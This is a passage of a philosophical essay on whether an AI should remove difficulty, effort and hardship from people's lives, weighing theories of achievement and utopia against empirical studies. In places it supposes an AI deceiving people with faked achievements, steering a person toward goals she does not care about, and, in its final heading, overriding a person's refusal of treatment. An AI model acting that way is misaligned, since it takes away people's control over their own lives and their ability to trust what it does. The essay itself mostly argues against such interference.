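Since people usually try to avoid difficulty, Bradford has to explain how it could make anything better. She relies on perfectionism, the view that exercising characteristic human capacities is good for us. Reason is one such capacity, and she argues that the will is another. Difficult activities exercise the will, so they have some value even if what they produce has none.

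One objection is that this would give everyone a reason to wash their clothes by hand. Bradford replies that people do take up such work, baking bread or brewing beer when they could easily buy better, but that most of us have more valuable achievements to pursue than laundry. Her view therefore gives an AI no reason to leave Ines with the washing, because Ines could spend the time she saved on the cello.

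Thomas Hurka explains the value of difficulty by how people's goals fit together. In his half of Hurka and Tasioulas's *Games and the Good*, he offers a simple model in which each goal a person achieves, other than by luck, counts for one unit, plus one for every goal she achieved as a means to it. Suppose Ines wants to perform a suite. She has to learn the notes and build stamina, and each of these involves two smaller tasks. The four small tasks are worth 1 unit each, the two larger ones 3 each, and the performance 7, for a total of 17. Seven unconnected tasks would total only 7. If the AI gave her the skill overnight, the performance might be worth only 1 unit. If she did all the preparation but broke down on stage, she would lose the 7 units for the performance and keep the other 10.

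In the model, valuable activities tend to be hard because a plan with more parts can go wrong in more places. The model gives little weight to repetitive chores. But it doesn't explain the value of brute physical effort, and Hurka admits he is unsure why we admire weightlifters more than people who win pie-eating contests.

Even if difficulty is good, it doesn't follow that an AI has a reason to put obstacles in people's way. *Not Always Worth the Effort* (Hirji 2018) shows why in a response to Bradford, who compares two novelists who write equally good books. One writes in fairly normal circumstances, while the other has lost his wife, house and dog and is struggling with his mental health. Bradford thinks the second writer's achievement is greater. Hirji responds with a pair of equally gifted poets, adapted from Virginia Woolf. William goes to school, has time to write, and produces masterpieces.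 His sister Judith has to marry against her will, scribbles sonnets between household chores, and produces middling poems. Bradford's account implies that Judith's achievement may have more essential value than William's, and more than her own would have had if she had been free to write better poems.

Bradford can say that we underrate what Judith overcame, and perhaps we do. But Hirji argues that even if Judith and William struggled equally, they struggled with different things. William's difficulties were part of writing poetry, while many of Judith's only kept her from it. An AI could use this distinction to decide which difficulties to remove. It could cure Ines's arthritis, find her a better cello and give her free afternoons without making the suites any less of an achievement, because the obstacles it removed aren't part of learning to play. Small hands would be a harder case, since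 much of a cellist's skill is finding ways to play with the hands she has.

### A good that leaves someone cold

Suppose the AI consults its list and decides that Ines would achieve more as a mathematician. She has the talent, but mathematics bores her. Could a life spent proving brilliant theorems be good for her if she never cared about any of them?

Peter Railton made the best-known version of this objection in 1986. He argued that what is good for a person must be able to engage her in some way, at least if she were rational and aware. A list that ignores her concerns might describe a good life for someone else.

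Guy Fletcher replied in 2013 that the objection misdescribes the list, because the usual goods already involve the person's own attitudes. Nobody has a friend she doesn't care about, and nobody achieves a goal she never had. This answers the objection better for friendship than for achievement, because people can adopt a goal for bad reasons. Ines, for example, might prove theorems for years because the AI kept praising her.

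Another reply is that people can be wrong about their own good. A depressed man may feel nothing about the children he has raised well, and it seems odd to say that his relationship with them has stopped being good for him. But the man presumably cared about them before he became ill and would again if he recovered, whereas Ines has never cared about mathematics.

Hybrid theories, which count a listed good only when the person also wants or enjoys it, give the objection more weight. On these theories, theorems would do nothing for Ines if they bored her, and neither would a passion for something worthless, such as counting blades of grass. The second result troubles some people because they think harmless pleasure is good for someone whatever its source. A hybrid theory must also specify when the person has to want or enjoy the good, since many people hate training for a marathon but are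 glad for years afterward that they did it.

Hurka's view is close to a hybrid theory, but the two would lead an AI to give different advice. He thinks that difficulty is good and that loving something good for what makes it good is a further good. A concert pianist who loathes playing therefore gets less good from it than one who loves it, but still gets some. On a hybrid theory he gets none, and an AI that cared about him would have no reason to encourage him to continue for his own sake. The hybrid theory is safer for an AI to follow, because an AI that may promote goods people don't care about can justify a great deal of interference. But the AI shouldn't give up on people too quickly. Someone who has never touched a cello can't yet care about playing one, so the AI would have reason to let her try.

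### The Grasshopper's utopia

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), Bernard Suits asks what people would do if machines had removed every need for effort. He sides with the grasshopper in Aesop's fable, who plays all summer and starves in winter, against the ants who work. Suits thinks the purpose of sensible work is to make that work unnecessary. The Marginalian's *The Grasshopper, the Game of Life, and the “Lusory Attitude”* (2026) quotes his remark that the ideal of prudence, like that of preventive medicine, is "its own extinction".

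He defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". The definition has three parts.

- *A goal that someone could describe without mentioning the game.* In golf, it is getting a ball into a hole.
- *Rules that forbid the most efficient means.* A golfer may not carry the ball down the fairway and drop it in.
- *A willingness to accept the rules because they make the game possible.* Suits calls this the lusory attitude, from the Latin for "game".

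The last part excludes people who are stuck with inefficient means. As Hurka points out, a farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine isn't playing a game. If he owned the machine and left it in the barn because he enjoyed using a scythe, he would be playing one.

*Homo Ludens* (Kontos, 1981), a review of Suits's book, describes his utopia. Machines do all the work and provide everything people want, and people no longer quarrel. Newcomers travel and lie in the sun until they get bored after ten years or so. One takes up carpentry, though anybody can have a house instantly. Another does scientific research, though the computers already hold every answer, just as people solve a crossword without waiting for the next day's solution. Both could get the result more easily and choose not to, so by Suits's definition they are playing games. Suits concludes that games would be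 the essence of life in utopia, and urges people to start inventing good ones now.

Hurka accepts the definition but not the claim that games are the highest good. In a short New Statesman article, Hurka (2019) says that pleasure, understanding and love matter too. John Tasioulas, who wrote the other half of *Games and the Good*, thinks the main good in games is play rather than achievement. According to *Games and the Good Life*, he holds that achievement in a game has value only because playing it is already worthwhile. If he is right, an AI that wanted to preserve the good of games could worry less about keeping them hard. Ines, for example, gets something from swimming in the sea even on easy days.

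Judging by chess, many people would go on playing games even if machines were better at everything. In *What if Everything Goes Right?*, Burke (2026) observes that people still play chess widely, nearly thirty years after a computer beat the world champion. But he also thinks professional chess has become largely a matter of imitating machines, because players must study computer moves to compete.

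Christopher Yorke doubts that we can understand what Suits is promising. John Danaher reconstructs his argument on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2018). Nobody in Suits's utopia can suffer harm, which seems to rule out boxing. Nobody lies, which seems to rule out the board game Diplomacy. Nobody is bored, which rules out games of pure chance and, given unlimited time to study, perhaps chess. Yorke concludes that we have no idea what games would be left.

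Danaher replies that medicine could repair a boxer's injuries, that bluffing in Diplomacy isn't lying because everybody expects it, and that a game can be fun until people solve it. Carpentry and farming would also become games by default once nobody needed them. He worries instead that people are very good at finding new things to need. If food and shelter were free, people might compete for status as fiercely as they now compete for money. An AI could meet everyone's material needs and still leave plenty of struggle, much of it unpleasant.

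Suits had doubts of his own. Near the end of the book, a character called Skepticus objects that not everyone likes games and that people want their activities to have a purpose. The Grasshopper then has a vision in which the citizens decide that a life of games is hardly worth living. They undermine their automatic machinery, and their pastimes become tasks they must do to survive.

### When nothing depends on success

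The citizens in the Grasshopper's vision would have plenty of achievements by Bradford's definition, so they must be missing something else. Hurka identifies it by comparing a statesman who frees a nation with the winner of a chess tournament. Their achievements may be equally complex and difficult, but we admire the statesman more. Hurka thinks that when an activity brings about something good, the activity itself becomes better, beyond the value of the result. In utopia, people could still farm or practice medicine, but everyone they fed or cured could have had food or a cure at the push of a button.

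Chosen obstacles can't make up for this loss. Ines could set herself harder suites, but she couldn't make a pupil need her if the AI taught better. Teslo (2026) argues in *Curing cancer won’t redeem AI* that people fear losing human agency and purpose to AI, and that medical cures won't remove this fear.

But the loss can't justify leaving anyone ill. A doctor's work is valuable because it is good for patients to recover, and a doctor who wanted disease to continue so she could keep curing it would have forgotten what her work was for. Hurka himself thinks a world without such work could still be better on balance. He compares the loss with G. E. Moore's point that the best possible world could contain no compassion for real pain, which nobody would take as a reason to hurt people.

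The argument is stronger when leaving a task to people does no serious harm. Ines's brother needs someone to cook for his birthday. The AI would cook a better meal, but he would rather have Ines's, and both of them are better off if she cooks. An AI that did everything it could do well would deprive people of many chances to be useful, in exchange for very small improvements.

### What Bostrom thinks would remain

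The birthday dinner is the kind of case that matters in Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, because its value depends on who cooks. Matthew Hammerton's (2024) review explains the book's distinction between shallow and deep redundancy. In shallow redundancy, machines do all the paid work. Bostrom thinks people could live well then if their culture taught them to enjoy things such as art, sport, nature and conversation. *Book review*, a discussion of *Deep Utopia* on GreaterWrong, mentions two of his examples, children and the retired, who already live without jobs and don't seem to have failed at anything.

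Deep redundancy goes further, because even the things people do for their own benefit become unnecessary. Tiny machines could keep Ines fit while she slept, and direct changes to her brain could teach her anything, so she would not need to swim or study. This is the post-instrumental condition, and most of the book is about what could give people a purpose in it.

Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* arranges the book's suggestions by how much a person demands. Someone who wants only to feel good could have endless bliss. Someone who finds that too shallow could appreciate great art or enjoy a good cup of tea, pleasures that don't run out as discoveries do. People who want to be able to fail could take up sports and games, such as climbing Everest without the AI's help.

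People who want to make a difference are harder to satisfy. In one of Bostrom's schemes, one person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climber can save someone from sadness. The reviewer finds this a little gimmicky, and it does seem perverse to create a problem so that someone can solve it. The reviewer suggests that competing for a team one's community cares about would be more natural. Bostrom also points to religious rituals, which a robot can't perform on a believer's behalf, and to honouring the dead. If Ines's grandmother had wanted her descendants to remember her, a machine's memory of her would not fulfil that wish.

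These last suggestions succeed because who does the thing is part of the goal. The same is true of the birthday dinner, and of being a particular child's mother. An AI that is better at every task still can't be Ines, so purposes of this kind would survive even deep redundancy. They might not be enough for a surgeon or an inventor who wanted to do something that strangers needed. The reviewer replies that most people don't do that now, which is true of inventions but less true of ordinary jobs, since a bus driver, for example, gets hundreds of strangers to work.

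Thaddeus Metz's theory of meaning requires people to be oriented towards what is good in a way that produces value, which they could hardly do if all effort were redundant. Bostrom also suggests, more generally, that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough, and he develops a theory on which a life can have meaning without producing anything. He thinks beauty and pleasure might make up for a lack of meaning, and that an AI could set absorbing challenges for people, which he calls "artificial purpose".

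Hammerton finds Bostrom's discussion rewarding but inconclusive. He argues that it isn't enough to say great pleasure might compensate for lost meaning without explaining how to weigh the two. He also complains that Bostrom offers a theory of meaning that suits utopia without systematically defending it against rival theories. An AI that had to act could not leave these questions open, but it could avoid settling them for everyone if people who cared about producing value could keep some useful work and people who didn't could stop.

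Astral Codex Ten's reviewer doubts that even sport would survive. If scientists understood genes and training perfectly, a computer could tell a weightlifter exactly what he would lift in two years, and competitions would lose their suspense. This seems right about contests but less so about lifting, since he would still have to do the training. A more serious problem is that an athlete could have a better body built for him. People who wanted a fair contest would need to ban this and enforce the ban, and they might need the AI to referee.

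The essayist David Chapman is less worried about this. In *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe* (2026), he imagines AI averting disaster and solving people's problems. He expects many meanings to change but few to disappear, and points out that new meanings replace old ones all the time. He says only a minority of people find their work meaningful. Many others enjoy the company but find the work tedious, so he thinks they might be happier in a greatly improved kind of village life.

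This is a useful correction to philosophers, who tend to like their jobs, but it doesn't help the minority to which Ines belongs. Chapman also argues that losing hope for the future might be good, because hope distracts people from the present. That goes too far, because looking forward to Friday's concert makes Ines's practice on Tuesday better, and she can hope to play well on Friday no matter how many problems the AI has solved.

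### The feeling of struggle without the fact

An AI might try to satisfy everyone by giving people the experience of succeeding at something difficult and important. Ines could spend a week in a tank and come out believing that she had practised for twenty years, played the suites badly at first and eventually moved an audience to tears. If only experience matters, this would be as good as actually doing it.

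Nozick invented the experience machine to show that things besides experience matter. Most people say they would refuse to plug in, and philosophers have often taken this as strong evidence that we want to do things, not just feel as though we are doing them. But people might instead refuse because they fear the machine will break down, feel responsible for their families, or dislike giving up the life they have.

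To test the last of these, Felipe De Brigard reversed the example in a 2010 paper. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that he asked students with no background in philosophy to imagine that they were already in a machine and could choose to be unplugged. He told different groups different things about their lives outside.

| What the students learned about their real lives | Share who would stay in the machine |
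|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| They are prisoners in a maximum-security jail | 87% |
| They are multimillionaire artists living in Monaco | 50% |
| Real life is nothing like the life they have known | 59% |

Half of the participants chose to stay in the machine even when they would have had a fortune in Monaco in real life. If people cared about reality above almost everything else, nearly all of them should have left. But the groups were small, and Rowland points out that De Brigard reversed the status quo bias rather than removing it, since participants who were already in the machine would be biased towards staying.

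Dan Weijers designed a more balanced test in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013). Participants judged the case of Boris, a stranger who has just discovered that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose the machine or reality for the rest of his life, and neither is more familiar to him.

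Weijers compared this with simpler versions to find out which changes affected people's answers. In Nozick's original version, 16 per cent of people accepted the machine. Reducing distractions, such as worries about whether the machine would work, raised the share by 16 percentage points. Asking about a stranger instead of oneself and making the two lives equally familiar each added 12 points. With all three changes, a small majority favoured the machine.

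Status quo bias therefore seems to explain part of the usual refusal, but only 12 of the 40 points in these comparisons. Relationships may matter more, and many people who seem to refuse because they value reality may really want to protect their relationships. In a later American survey, 42 per cent of people said one should accept a place in a machine if it meant going in alone, compared with 68 per cent if friends and family had machines of their own.

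The experiments don't show that reality has no value. Nearly half of the people who considered Boris's case wanted him to choose reality, even though most of his best experiences had come from the machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* discusses some philosophers' objection that experts judge such cases better than students do. However, training in philosophy doesn't obviously make anyone an expert on what other people care about.

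Weijers and Nicholls (2018) outline an argument by Eden Lin that compares two people without asking anyone to choose between their lives. The lives feel exactly the same from the inside, but one person is in a machine. If the person outside the machine is better off, something besides experience must matter. Many people will agree that he is better off, but this doesn't show how much reality matters, because he gives up no happiness to live in it.

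The disagreement among Weijers's participants is a good reason for an AI not to give people false experiences without asking first. The AI can't find out afterwards whether someone minds without spoiling the illusion. The deception would also harm people outside the machine. If Ines knew that the AI sometimes faked achievements, she would have to wonder whether her own progress was real or whether the AI had retuned the cello to flatter her.

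None of this counts against simulations that people know about. A chess problem is as hard on a screen as on a wooden board. De Brigard notes in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) that people have found meaning and fulfilment in virtual worlds such as Second Life. Ines could climb a simulated mountain and rightly be proud of solving its problems, as long as she knew it was a simulation.

### Five difficulties

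The same AI could remove a difficulty altogether or leave it available to people who want it. What this costs depends on the difficulty.

**Hunger.** If the AI ended starvation, a farmer could no longer save his family by bringing in a harvest, and nobody could give her last loaf to a neighbour. These are real goods, but no decent person would keep famine for their sake. If the AI also removed ordinary appetite, people would enjoy dinner less, and a religious fast would no longer be a sacrifice. Making hunger optional would preserve appetite and fasting. We would lose only the goods that depend on people having no food, and we should be glad to lose those.

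**The pain of childbirth.** The child is the same with or without the pain, and most of what a mother values about the birth comes from the child. Some women do want to give birth without anaesthetic, though, and are proud of having done it. They would lose that if the AI made labour painless for everyone, but they would lose very little if it offered relief to those who asked, since many women can already have an epidural. The offer might expose women to pressure from relatives who think refusing relief is foolish, or from others who think accepting it is weak. Those people should keep their opinions to themselves, and the pressure is a poor reason to leave other women in pain.

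**Learning the violin.** If everyone could play perfectly from birth, there would still be music, but nobody would have learned to make it. If the AI instead offered the skill overnight to anyone who wanted it, people could still learn slowly, but it would be harder to keep going, because a student would know on every bad evening that she could play perfectly by morning. She could ask the AI to refuse her for a year. Ines, who teaches music, couldn't protect herself so easily. If all her pupils took the skill overnight, she would have nobody to teach, even though nobody had taken any option away from her. To prevent that, the AI would have to deny her pupils the skill, and they are surely entitled to it.

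**A dangerous climb.** An AI that caught every climber who fell would remove the danger but leave the rock just as hard to climb, and many climbers would be delighted. But some care about having no way out, and they can't get this by deciding not to call for help, because they know that they could. For them, having rescue always available would take away much of what compulsory rescue would. Bostrom briefly suggests areas where the AI is absent, so that anyone who dies there really dies. A climber would choose whether to enter, but couldn't choose to be rescued once inside. Astral Codex Ten's reviewer asks what should happen if she falls into a crevasse and shouts that she has changed her mind. Perhaps climbers could agree on a safe word beforehand, but those who wanted no way out would refuse one.

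**Grief.** An AI could reduce grief by keeping people alive, and those who would have mourned them would lose nothing they wanted to keep. It could also stop people feeling grief when someone died. If Ines's brother drowned and she felt fine the next morning, she would have lost part of her love for him, because loving him includes minding what happens to him. Making grief optional would do less damage, but still some. Ines could keep her grief by leaving it alone, but, like Velleman's patients, she might then have to justify her choice to her family. If she ended it, she might feel that she had abandoned her brother. However, grief sometimes leaves people unable to sleep, work or look after their children for years, and someone in that state may badly want help. The AI could help when asked, beginning with the sleeplessness, but it would be cruel to offer this at the funeral.

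## What happens when hardship and want are removed

An AI might leave people their grief or their cello practice because it believes hard things are good for them. Philosophers can explain why an achievement has to be difficult, but we need evidence to know whether people who escape difficulty end up worse off. No one has tested this by removing all hardship from someone's life. The nearest evidence comes from people who happened to suffer very little, people who suddenly became rich, citizens of rich and poor countries, and students with an AI that would do their homework.

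### People to whom little has gone wrong

In *Whatever Does Not Kill Us*, Seery, Holman and Silver (2010) gave 2,398 American adults a list of 37 kinds of bad event, such as a parent's death, an assault, serious money trouble or a flood, and asked which they had ever experienced, counting up to four instances of each. Over the next two years, they asked them several times about distress, post-traumatic stress symptoms, life satisfaction, and how far poor health interfered with work and social life.

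In general, the more bad events people had lived through, the worse they were doing. But people who had lived through two to four tended to do better than people who had lived through none. The table shows the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much people typically differ from one another, calculated from the study's coefficients. "A few" means the number of events at the best point on each curve, and "many" means more events than about 87 per cent of the sample had lived through.

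| Measure | A few bad events, compared with none | Many, compared with none |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | 0.13 lower | 0.38 higher |
| Interference with work and social life | 0.26 lower | 0.20 higher |
| Post-traumatic stress symptoms | 0.28 lower | 0.07 higher |
| Life satisfaction | 0.29 higher | About the same |

These benefits are modest. A gain of 0.29 standard deviations would move someone of average life satisfaction past about 11 per cent of other people.

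The researchers also looked at how people coped with new troubles over six months. Among people with no earlier adversity, one extra standard deviation of recent trouble went with a rise in distress of about 0.27 standard deviations. For people with a moderate history of adversity the rise was close to zero, and for people with a long history it was 0.12. This fits the psychologist Richard Dienstbier's theory that stress toughens people, much as exercise does, if it is limited and they have time to recover.

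Experiments on monkeys support the theory. Young monkeys exposed to occasional stress later coped better with new kinds of stress. In another experiment, infant monkeys that could control the delivery of their food and water grew up less fearful than monkeys that couldn't. If the benefit comes from a sense of control, an AI could give children challenges they can master and wouldn't need to let anything bad happen to them.

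The human evidence is weaker because nobody assigned people to hardship. Only 194 participants reported no bad events. Their average age was 44, and few people reach that age without a bereavement or a serious illness in the family, so some may have forgotten events or ticked "no" to get through the list. These participants were poorer, less conscientious and less emotionally stable than people with two to four bad events, though no more isolated. Seery and colleagues suggest that a lack of adversity could itself leave people less stable. They found much the same curve after allowing for personality and income, but accept that their data cannot establish causation.

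Even if a few bad events do make people stronger, an AI that reduced adversity would move most people towards the best range, at least at first. About 69 per cent of the sample had already had five or more bad events, and only 12 per cent had had none or one. Bereavements made up about 40 per cent of the events people reported, and nobody would arrange those for other people's good. At most, the finding is a reason not to protect people from every setback, and an AI that ended disease and ageing would still leave other setbacks.

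The evidence linking severe hardship to lasting harm is much stronger. *The Global Flourishing Study* (2025) covered 202,898 people in 22 countries and measured flourishing on a scale from 0 to 10. Adults who remembered being abused as children scored 0.34 points lower than those who did not, after the researchers adjusted for other childhood circumstances. Adults who had poor health in childhood scored 0.34 points lower than those who had good health, and those who had excellent health scored 0.46 points higher. *The accumulation of adverse life events across the life course* (2026) links a longer history of bad events to more depressive symptoms and lower life satisfaction.

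There were exceptions. In the United States and Argentina, people whose families had struggled for money found more meaning in life as adults. Across all 22 countries, people who had suffered abuse volunteered and helped more than others did, but were less inclined to show love and care. The volunteering should not be counted as a benefit of abuse, since there are kinder ways to learn to help others.

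### Growth that people report

Many people say that suffering changed them for the better, and Leo XIV's encyclical relies on such experiences. Psychologists usually measure this change with the Posttraumatic Growth Inventory, a questionnaire that asks people how much they have grown as a result of a trauma. To answer accurately, people have to remember what they were like before the trauma, compare that with what they are like now, and work out how much of the difference the trauma caused. People often report more growth on this questionnaire than researchers can otherwise measure, and Frank Infurna and Eranda Jayawickreme are among the psychologists who have studied why.

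A better method is to measure people before anything happens. *Perceptions of Change after a Trauma and Perceived Posttraumatic Growth* (Boals, Bedford and Callahan, 2019) compared scores from the start and end of a semester for 64 students who had gone through a traumatic event in between. The growth that students reported on the inventory had no significant relationship with the measured change in their scores. Yet the students knew roughly how they had changed. When they rated how well they had been functioning at the start of the semester, the change implied by those ratings matched the measured change. They seem to have been wrong only when asked what the trauma had done for them.

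*Retrospective and prospective measures of post-traumatic growth reflect different processes* describes a similar gap in patients who had received stem-cell transplants. The researchers found more signs of decline than of growth between the first week after the transplant and five months later. But five months is a short time to recover from such a treatment, and the first measurement came too late to show what the patients were like before the transplant.

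*What makes a thriver* points out that people report growth after very good experiences as well as after painful ones. People may report growth after pain because it comforts them to think that the pain had a purpose, but this doesn't explain the reports that follow good experiences. People may see growth in any event that feels important. Or good events may really help people grow, in which case an AI could give people more of them and leave out the traumas.

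An AI shouldn't correct a woman who says that cancer made her kinder. She may be right, and even if she isn't, the belief may help her live with what happened. But her account is poor evidence that cancer would make other people kinder, so an AI deciding whether to cure them should give it little weight.

### Effort that people avoid and seek

Unlike trauma, effort is something people often seek out. *The Effort Paradox* (Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola, 2018) reviews evidence that people and other animals tend to avoid effort but also value it. People value things more when they have worked for them, and they sometimes choose an activity, such as an ultramarathon, because it is hard. A later review, *Effort paradox redux* (Inzlicht, Campbell and Saunders), reaches the same conclusion.

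Neuroscience News' *Humans Avoid Wasted Effort* summarises another review of this research, which argues that people dislike wasted effort. On this view, people and animals prefer the easiest path only when every path leads to the same reward. Children of about six smile more after succeeding at a difficult task than at an easy one. Busy people are happier than idle ones, even when someone else has made them keep busy.

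This is encouraging for anyone who fears that people would become idle if they could, but an AI that could produce any result on request would create the situation in which people take the easiest path, because the reward would be the same whether or not they made an effort. People would keep making an effort only where it was part of what they wanted, as it is for Ines with the cello suites. The finding about busy people is also less useful than it looks, because it shows that having something to do can be better than having nothing to do, and people in a world of plenty would have a great deal to do.

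Nobody knows why people value effort. Inzlicht and colleagues note that people and animals associate effort with reward, which is reasonable in a world where most good things take work. If that association is the whole explanation, people who grew up in a world where effort was never rewarded might not come to value it, whereas they would if effort is rewarding in itself. Otto et al. (2026) report that there is also still no agreed explanation of why mental effort feels burdensome.

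Practice has made Ines play better for sixty-one years, so an AI could safely assume she would go on practising. It would have much less idea what to expect of a child who had never needed to practise anything.

### Suddenly having enough money

Lotteries come closer to a proper experiment because winning is random. In 2016, the economists Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed 3,334 Swedish lottery players, five to 22 years after the draws. Just over 400 of them had won at least 1.5 million kronor (roughly 230,000 US dollars). *A large lottery win makes us more content with life*, from the Swedish Institute for Social Research, summarises the results.

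The big winners were more satisfied with their lives than people who had won little or nothing, and the difference lasted more than a decade. They were also slightly happier, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance. Lindqvist suggests that people answer a question about happiness based on how they feel at the moment, and one about satisfaction based on whether they have what they think they can expect from life. The winners were much more content with their finances, but not with their health, friends or families. Most still had a good part of the money after ten years. Many worked shorter hours, which the researchers think may partly explain their greater satisfaction.

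The study is good evidence against the idea that easy money ruins people. But it isn't evidence about what happens when nobody needs to work, because a prize of this size would not support most people for life. Retired people are closer to that situation. In *The Global Flourishing Study*, they scored 7.32 out of 10 for flourishing, slightly above employees at 7.20 and well above unemployed people who were looking for a job, at 6.51. So people can flourish without paid work, at least if they have had a career and have a pension. Part of retired people's advantage comes from age, because older people generally scored higher than younger ones whether or not they worked. The unemployed had lost their income, and often their social standing, as well as their work. An AI could easily replace the income, but standing would be harder to replace because it depends on other people.

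### What abundance can't give to everyone

Economists call something a *positional good* if its value to one person depends on how much of it other people have. Status is the clearest example. An AI could make everyone a better runner than today's Olympic champion, but each race would still have only one winner.

Some things are scarce because there is only one of them. Suppose ten families want the house on the headland, and the AI makes all of them ten times as rich. Each can now bid ten times as much, so the same family buys the house at ten times the price, and the other nine still can't buy it. The AI could build another house on another headland, or a perfect simulation of the first. Some families would be delighted with that, but it would not help a family that wanted the original or a view none of its friends had.

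An AI therefore couldn't honestly promise to end envy, but it could make losing matter less by helping people find more things to be good at. If a town has twenty choirs instead of one, twenty people can each be the best soprano in their choir, though each will know about the other nineteen.

Positional goods also make the Swedish results harder to apply. A lottery winner becomes richer than she was and richer than her neighbours, and the lottery study cannot separate the effects of the two. If she is more satisfied partly because she has overtaken her neighbours, some of the benefit would disappear if everyone became rich at once. On the other hand, nobody would then have to watch a neighbour get ahead.

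### More meaning in poor countries

Comparing countries might avoid this problem, because most people in a rich country are rich by the world's standards. *Residents of Poor Nations Have a Greater Sense of Meaning in Life* (Oishi and Diener, 2014) used a Gallup survey of 132 nations. People in rich countries were much more satisfied with their lives, but people in poor ones were more likely to think their lives had meaning. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Residents of Poorer Nations Find Greater Meaning in Life*, over 140,000 people took part in 2007 and answered the question "Do you feel your life has an important purpose or meaning?"

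More recently, *The Global Flourishing Study* also found that meaning fell as national income per person rose. This seems at first to support the fear that plenty would make life empty.

But a pattern across countries need not hold among the people in them. Oishi found that Americans who were more satisfied with life also tended to find it more meaningful. *Perceived meaning of life and satisfaction with life*, which draws on 171 earlier findings, also reports that meaning and satisfaction go together among individuals but apparently move in opposite directions across nations. Something else about rich countries could therefore explain why fewer people there find their lives meaningful.

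Oishi and Diener think religion is the most likely explanation for the difference in meaning between poor and rich countries. People in poor countries were more religious, and this accounted for part of the difference even after the researchers allowed for education, birth rates and individualism. If religion is what gives these people's lives meaning, then poverty is not, and an AI could end poverty without interfering with their faith.

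Growing rich may weaken religion. People who rely on prayer and their congregation to get through hard times may need both less when times are good. If so, an AI that made people richer could reduce the meaning in their lives without interfering with their beliefs. Oishi and Diener had answers from only one year, so they couldn't tell whether countries lose faith and meaning as they grow richer. They hoped to follow countries over time to find out.

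Even if people did lose some meaning when they escaped poverty, that wouldn't justify leaving anyone poor, just as the good things that depend on famine wouldn't justify keeping famine. *The Global Flourishing Study* sensibly concludes that societies should look for ways to have both wealth and meaning.

### When AI does the homework

AI can already remove some of the difficulty of schoolwork, and researchers can randomly assign which students get it. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues for the SCALE Initiative, was published at Stanford in November. It identified 52 studies that could properly test cause and effect, from a collection of 1,686 papers. Students were more likely to learn when AI explained material or guided their practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently.

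Several of these studies found that students did well with AI and badly without it. Brazilian undergraduates prepared a presentation faster with AI but did worse on a surprise test of the material. Canadian beginners who had AI write whole programs completed the task but understood little of the code. In a school experiment in Turkey, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) compared a plain chatbot with a tutoring version that gave hints instead of answers. Students who had practised with the plain chatbot did worse than others once they had to work alone, but the tutoring version largely avoided this harm.

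One comparison used an online maths platform. Students could easily paste its text problems into a chatbot, but not its graph problems. After ChatGPT came out, they spent less time practising the text problems than the graph problems, and did relatively worse on text problems in supervised tests. Since the same students did both kinds of problem on the same platform, it is hard to think of an explanation other than chatbot use.

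AI built for teaching doesn't always solve the problem. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at a large American university. Final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in course sections with access to an AI tutor than in sections without it, enough to move an average student down to about the 36th percentile. Students' activity on the course website fell by 0.90 standard deviations, which suggests that the tutor replaced other work that would have taught them more. Students whose parents had not been to college appeared to lose the most.

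*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) contrasts this trial with a study of middle-school pupils, in which a little AI-guided maths practice may have helped those who were struggling. The economist David Deming has also become more hopeful. His *The education of an AI skeptic* (2026) counts 75 studies, of which 49 had broadly positive results, 16 mixed or null and 10 negative. Positive studies might be easier to publish, but the proportions were almost the same among the 14 studies that had definitely registered their plans in advance.

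A count like this gives a weak study as much weight as a strong one, so it has to be read with care. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports that an audit found serious flaws in published summaries of research on AI in education, all of which were favourable. Still, Deming's advice agrees with what Walker's team found. He thinks students should do their own thinking first and then use AI as a tutor and critic, and he warns that letting it think for them gives them an illusion of mastery.

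Students often can't tell when AI help isn't improving their learning. In several of the studies that Walker and colleagues reviewed, students liked working with AI or found the work lighter but learned no more. An AI that judged its help by how satisfied people were could weaken their abilities for years before anyone complained.

Leaving people free to do things the hard way may not be enough, either. *Access is Not Enough* describes two trials of an AI reading platform in elementary schools. When children had set times for using it on their own, nearly half never did, and the rest averaged two to five minutes a week. The researchers responded by adding an adult who encouraged the children without teaching them. Ines's pupils might likewise keep practising because she expects them on Thursday, even if the AI can tell them more about bowing than she can.

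### How much hardship, and what kind

The hardships that seem to help people are mostly small enough to recover from, and people usually have some control over them. Difficult practice is the best-supported example, because randomised trials show that students who skip it can end up knowing less. A few serious misfortunes may also make people more resilient, but the evidence for this comes from an observational study with a small comparison group. There is no good evidence that abuse, chronic illness or poverty benefits most of the people who experience it. An AI could therefore cure diseases and end poverty without worrying that it was depriving people of something they need, and still usually give students a hint before the answer.

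How long it should keep that habit is less certain, because the harm in the classroom studies depends on students needing their skills later. Someone who can't solve an equation without a chatbot will struggle in an exam. This would matter less in a world with no exams and an AI that was always available, although she would depend on the AI completely and would have missed the achievement of learning. The studies also concern AI that does things for people rather than giving them skills, so they don't show whether a pupil would be worse off if she gained the ability to play the violin overnight.

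The people in all of these studies still lived in a world that depended on human effort. The lottery winners bought bread that someone else had worked to bake, and the retirees had spent decades learning that work gets things done. An AI that removed the need for effort altogether would go far beyond anything researchers have observed. If it removed that need gradually, it could at least see how people got on before it removed more.

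## When a refusal of help may be overridden

Suppose the AI knows Ines very well and concludes that she would be better off if she stopped ageing. It gives her its reasons, and she still says no. Whether it may treat her anyway depends partly on why she refuses.

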